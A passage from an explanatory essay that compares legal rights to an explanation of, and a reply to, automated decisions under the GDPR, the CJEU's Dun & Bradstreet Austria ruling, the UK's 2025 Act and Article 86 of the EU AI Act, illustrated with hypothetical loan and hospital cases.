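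Finally, answers need a deadline that fits the harm. Nadia could wait two weeks for an answer about her mortgage, unless somebody else was about to buy the house. For a patient in severe pain, two weeks would be much too long, and even a day might be. If Helen misses the deadline, the case should go automatically to her manager or an outside body, since otherwise the hospital could win by doing nothing. If the facts are still uncertain, Helen could give a proper interim answer by saying what she has found so far and, if it is medically safe, restoring the treatment while she investigates.

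These requirements would cost money, and a small clinic might not be able to afford a Helen for every shift. It could share one with other clinics, or use automated scores only for decisions that its existing staff have time to review. If it can do neither, it has a good reason not to let a score stop anyone's treatment.

### Rights to an explanation and to a reply

None of the laws below would have helped Kathryn, who was in the United States. They are easier to compare if we imagine that Nadia's bank is in Vienna or in Leeds. In Vienna, she could use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and perhaps the AI Act. In Leeds, she would depend on the UK's version of the GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended.

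| Rule | Who must answer whom | What the person can obtain | Whether she may reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation that controls the data, to the person the data describe | Notice of automated decision-making and meaningful information about its logic | Not under this article |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same | Human intervention | Yes, she may contest the decision in certain circumstances |
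| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of certain high-risk systems, to the person its decision affects | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not under this article |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The organisation that controls the data, to the person the data describe | Information about the decision and human intervention | Yes, she may make representations and contest the decision |

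Article 15 left it unclear how much a company had to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this in February 2025, in a case about the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A company could meet this requirement by explaining how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, but not by just handing over a complicated formula. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

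An explanation of this kind would have helped Nadia only if the bank did it well. She scored 52 and needed 60. She would have scored 59 without the missed payment, and 57 without the deduction for moving house. If the bank changed one fact at a time, it could truthfully tell her that neither made the difference. But removing both would have given her 64. The bank would need to tell her about the combination, or she might see no point in challenging either.

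The mobile phone company refused the contract, but under the ruling Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had carried out the assessment, had to explain it. The customer can therefore get an explanation from the organisation that knows most about the score. But she may have to deal with one company about the explanation and another about the contract, as Kathryn might have had to deal with both Bamboo Health and the hospital.

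Article 22 comes closer to a dialogue, because it lets people contest a decision and involves a human. But it covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. If a loan officer at Nadia's bank had seriously considered the score before refusing the loan, Nadia could lose the right to contest the refusal under this article, although she would have just as much reason to object to the rule about moving. Kathryn's treatment might also have fallen outside it, depending on how much thought hospital staff gave to her score.

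The GDPR sets a deadline for requests, normally one month, which the organisation can extend by two more if a request is complicated. A deadline that long is tolerable for many financial decisions but nearly useless to a patient in hospital. The GDPR also requires the organisation to provide a human, but doesn't give the person a right to deal with the same one throughout.

The UK's 2025 Act relaxed the restrictions on when organisations may make important decisions automatically, but requires safeguards when they do. In Leeds, Nadia could make representations to the bank, obtain human intervention and contest the refusal. Like Article 22, these safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Their reach will depend heavily on what counts as meaningful, since a clerk who approves 200 refusals in an hour is barely involved.

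### The delayed right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act could fill part of this gap. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the provision gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The company that made the system is responsible for giving the deployer the information it needs, but does not have to answer those people itself. This matches the sensible rule that the deployer should answer first.

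Annex III, the list of uses to which Article 86 applies, includes assessing people's creditworthiness. According to Legal 500, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement in a decision does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. Nadia could therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86 even if a loan officer's involvement meant she had no right to contest the decision under Article 22. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026.

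The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. In July, however, the European Union adopted an amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. These include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the supplier's duty to inform the deployer. The Omnibus neither amends Article 86 nor lists it among the postponed provisions, so the right to an explanation seems to have formally applied since August 2026, but with little practical effect until the rules it depends on also apply.

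Even then, many people may not benefit. The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If Nadia's bank installs its scoring program in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it may never owe her an explanation under Article 86. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

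The parents of the boy the robot dog ran into could not use Article 86. Its right to an explanation covers only systems listed in Annex III, and toys come under Annex I. The right also applies only to decisions, and nobody at the manufacturer decided that the dog should run into him. The main rules for high-risk systems under Annex I, which will apply from 2 August 2028, might make the dog safer.

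These rights concern the decision about Nadia, so they don't cover her last request, that the bank stop counting moves that an employer requires. A regulator is better placed to pursue it. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some AI systems, powers that look much like a dialogue. Its inspectors can ask a company's staff for explanations and record their answers. The Office must send the company its preliminary findings before ruling against it, and can hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company proposes changes. It can then make those commitments binding and impose daily penalties if the company breaks them.

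These powers mostly cover systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A bank's own scoring program would usually fall outside them. Where the powers apply, an affected person can prompt an investigation by complaining. But the provisions on structured dialogue and commitments don't give her a right to take part in the discussion, so the company and the AI Office could agree on a reform that she would have told them was useless.
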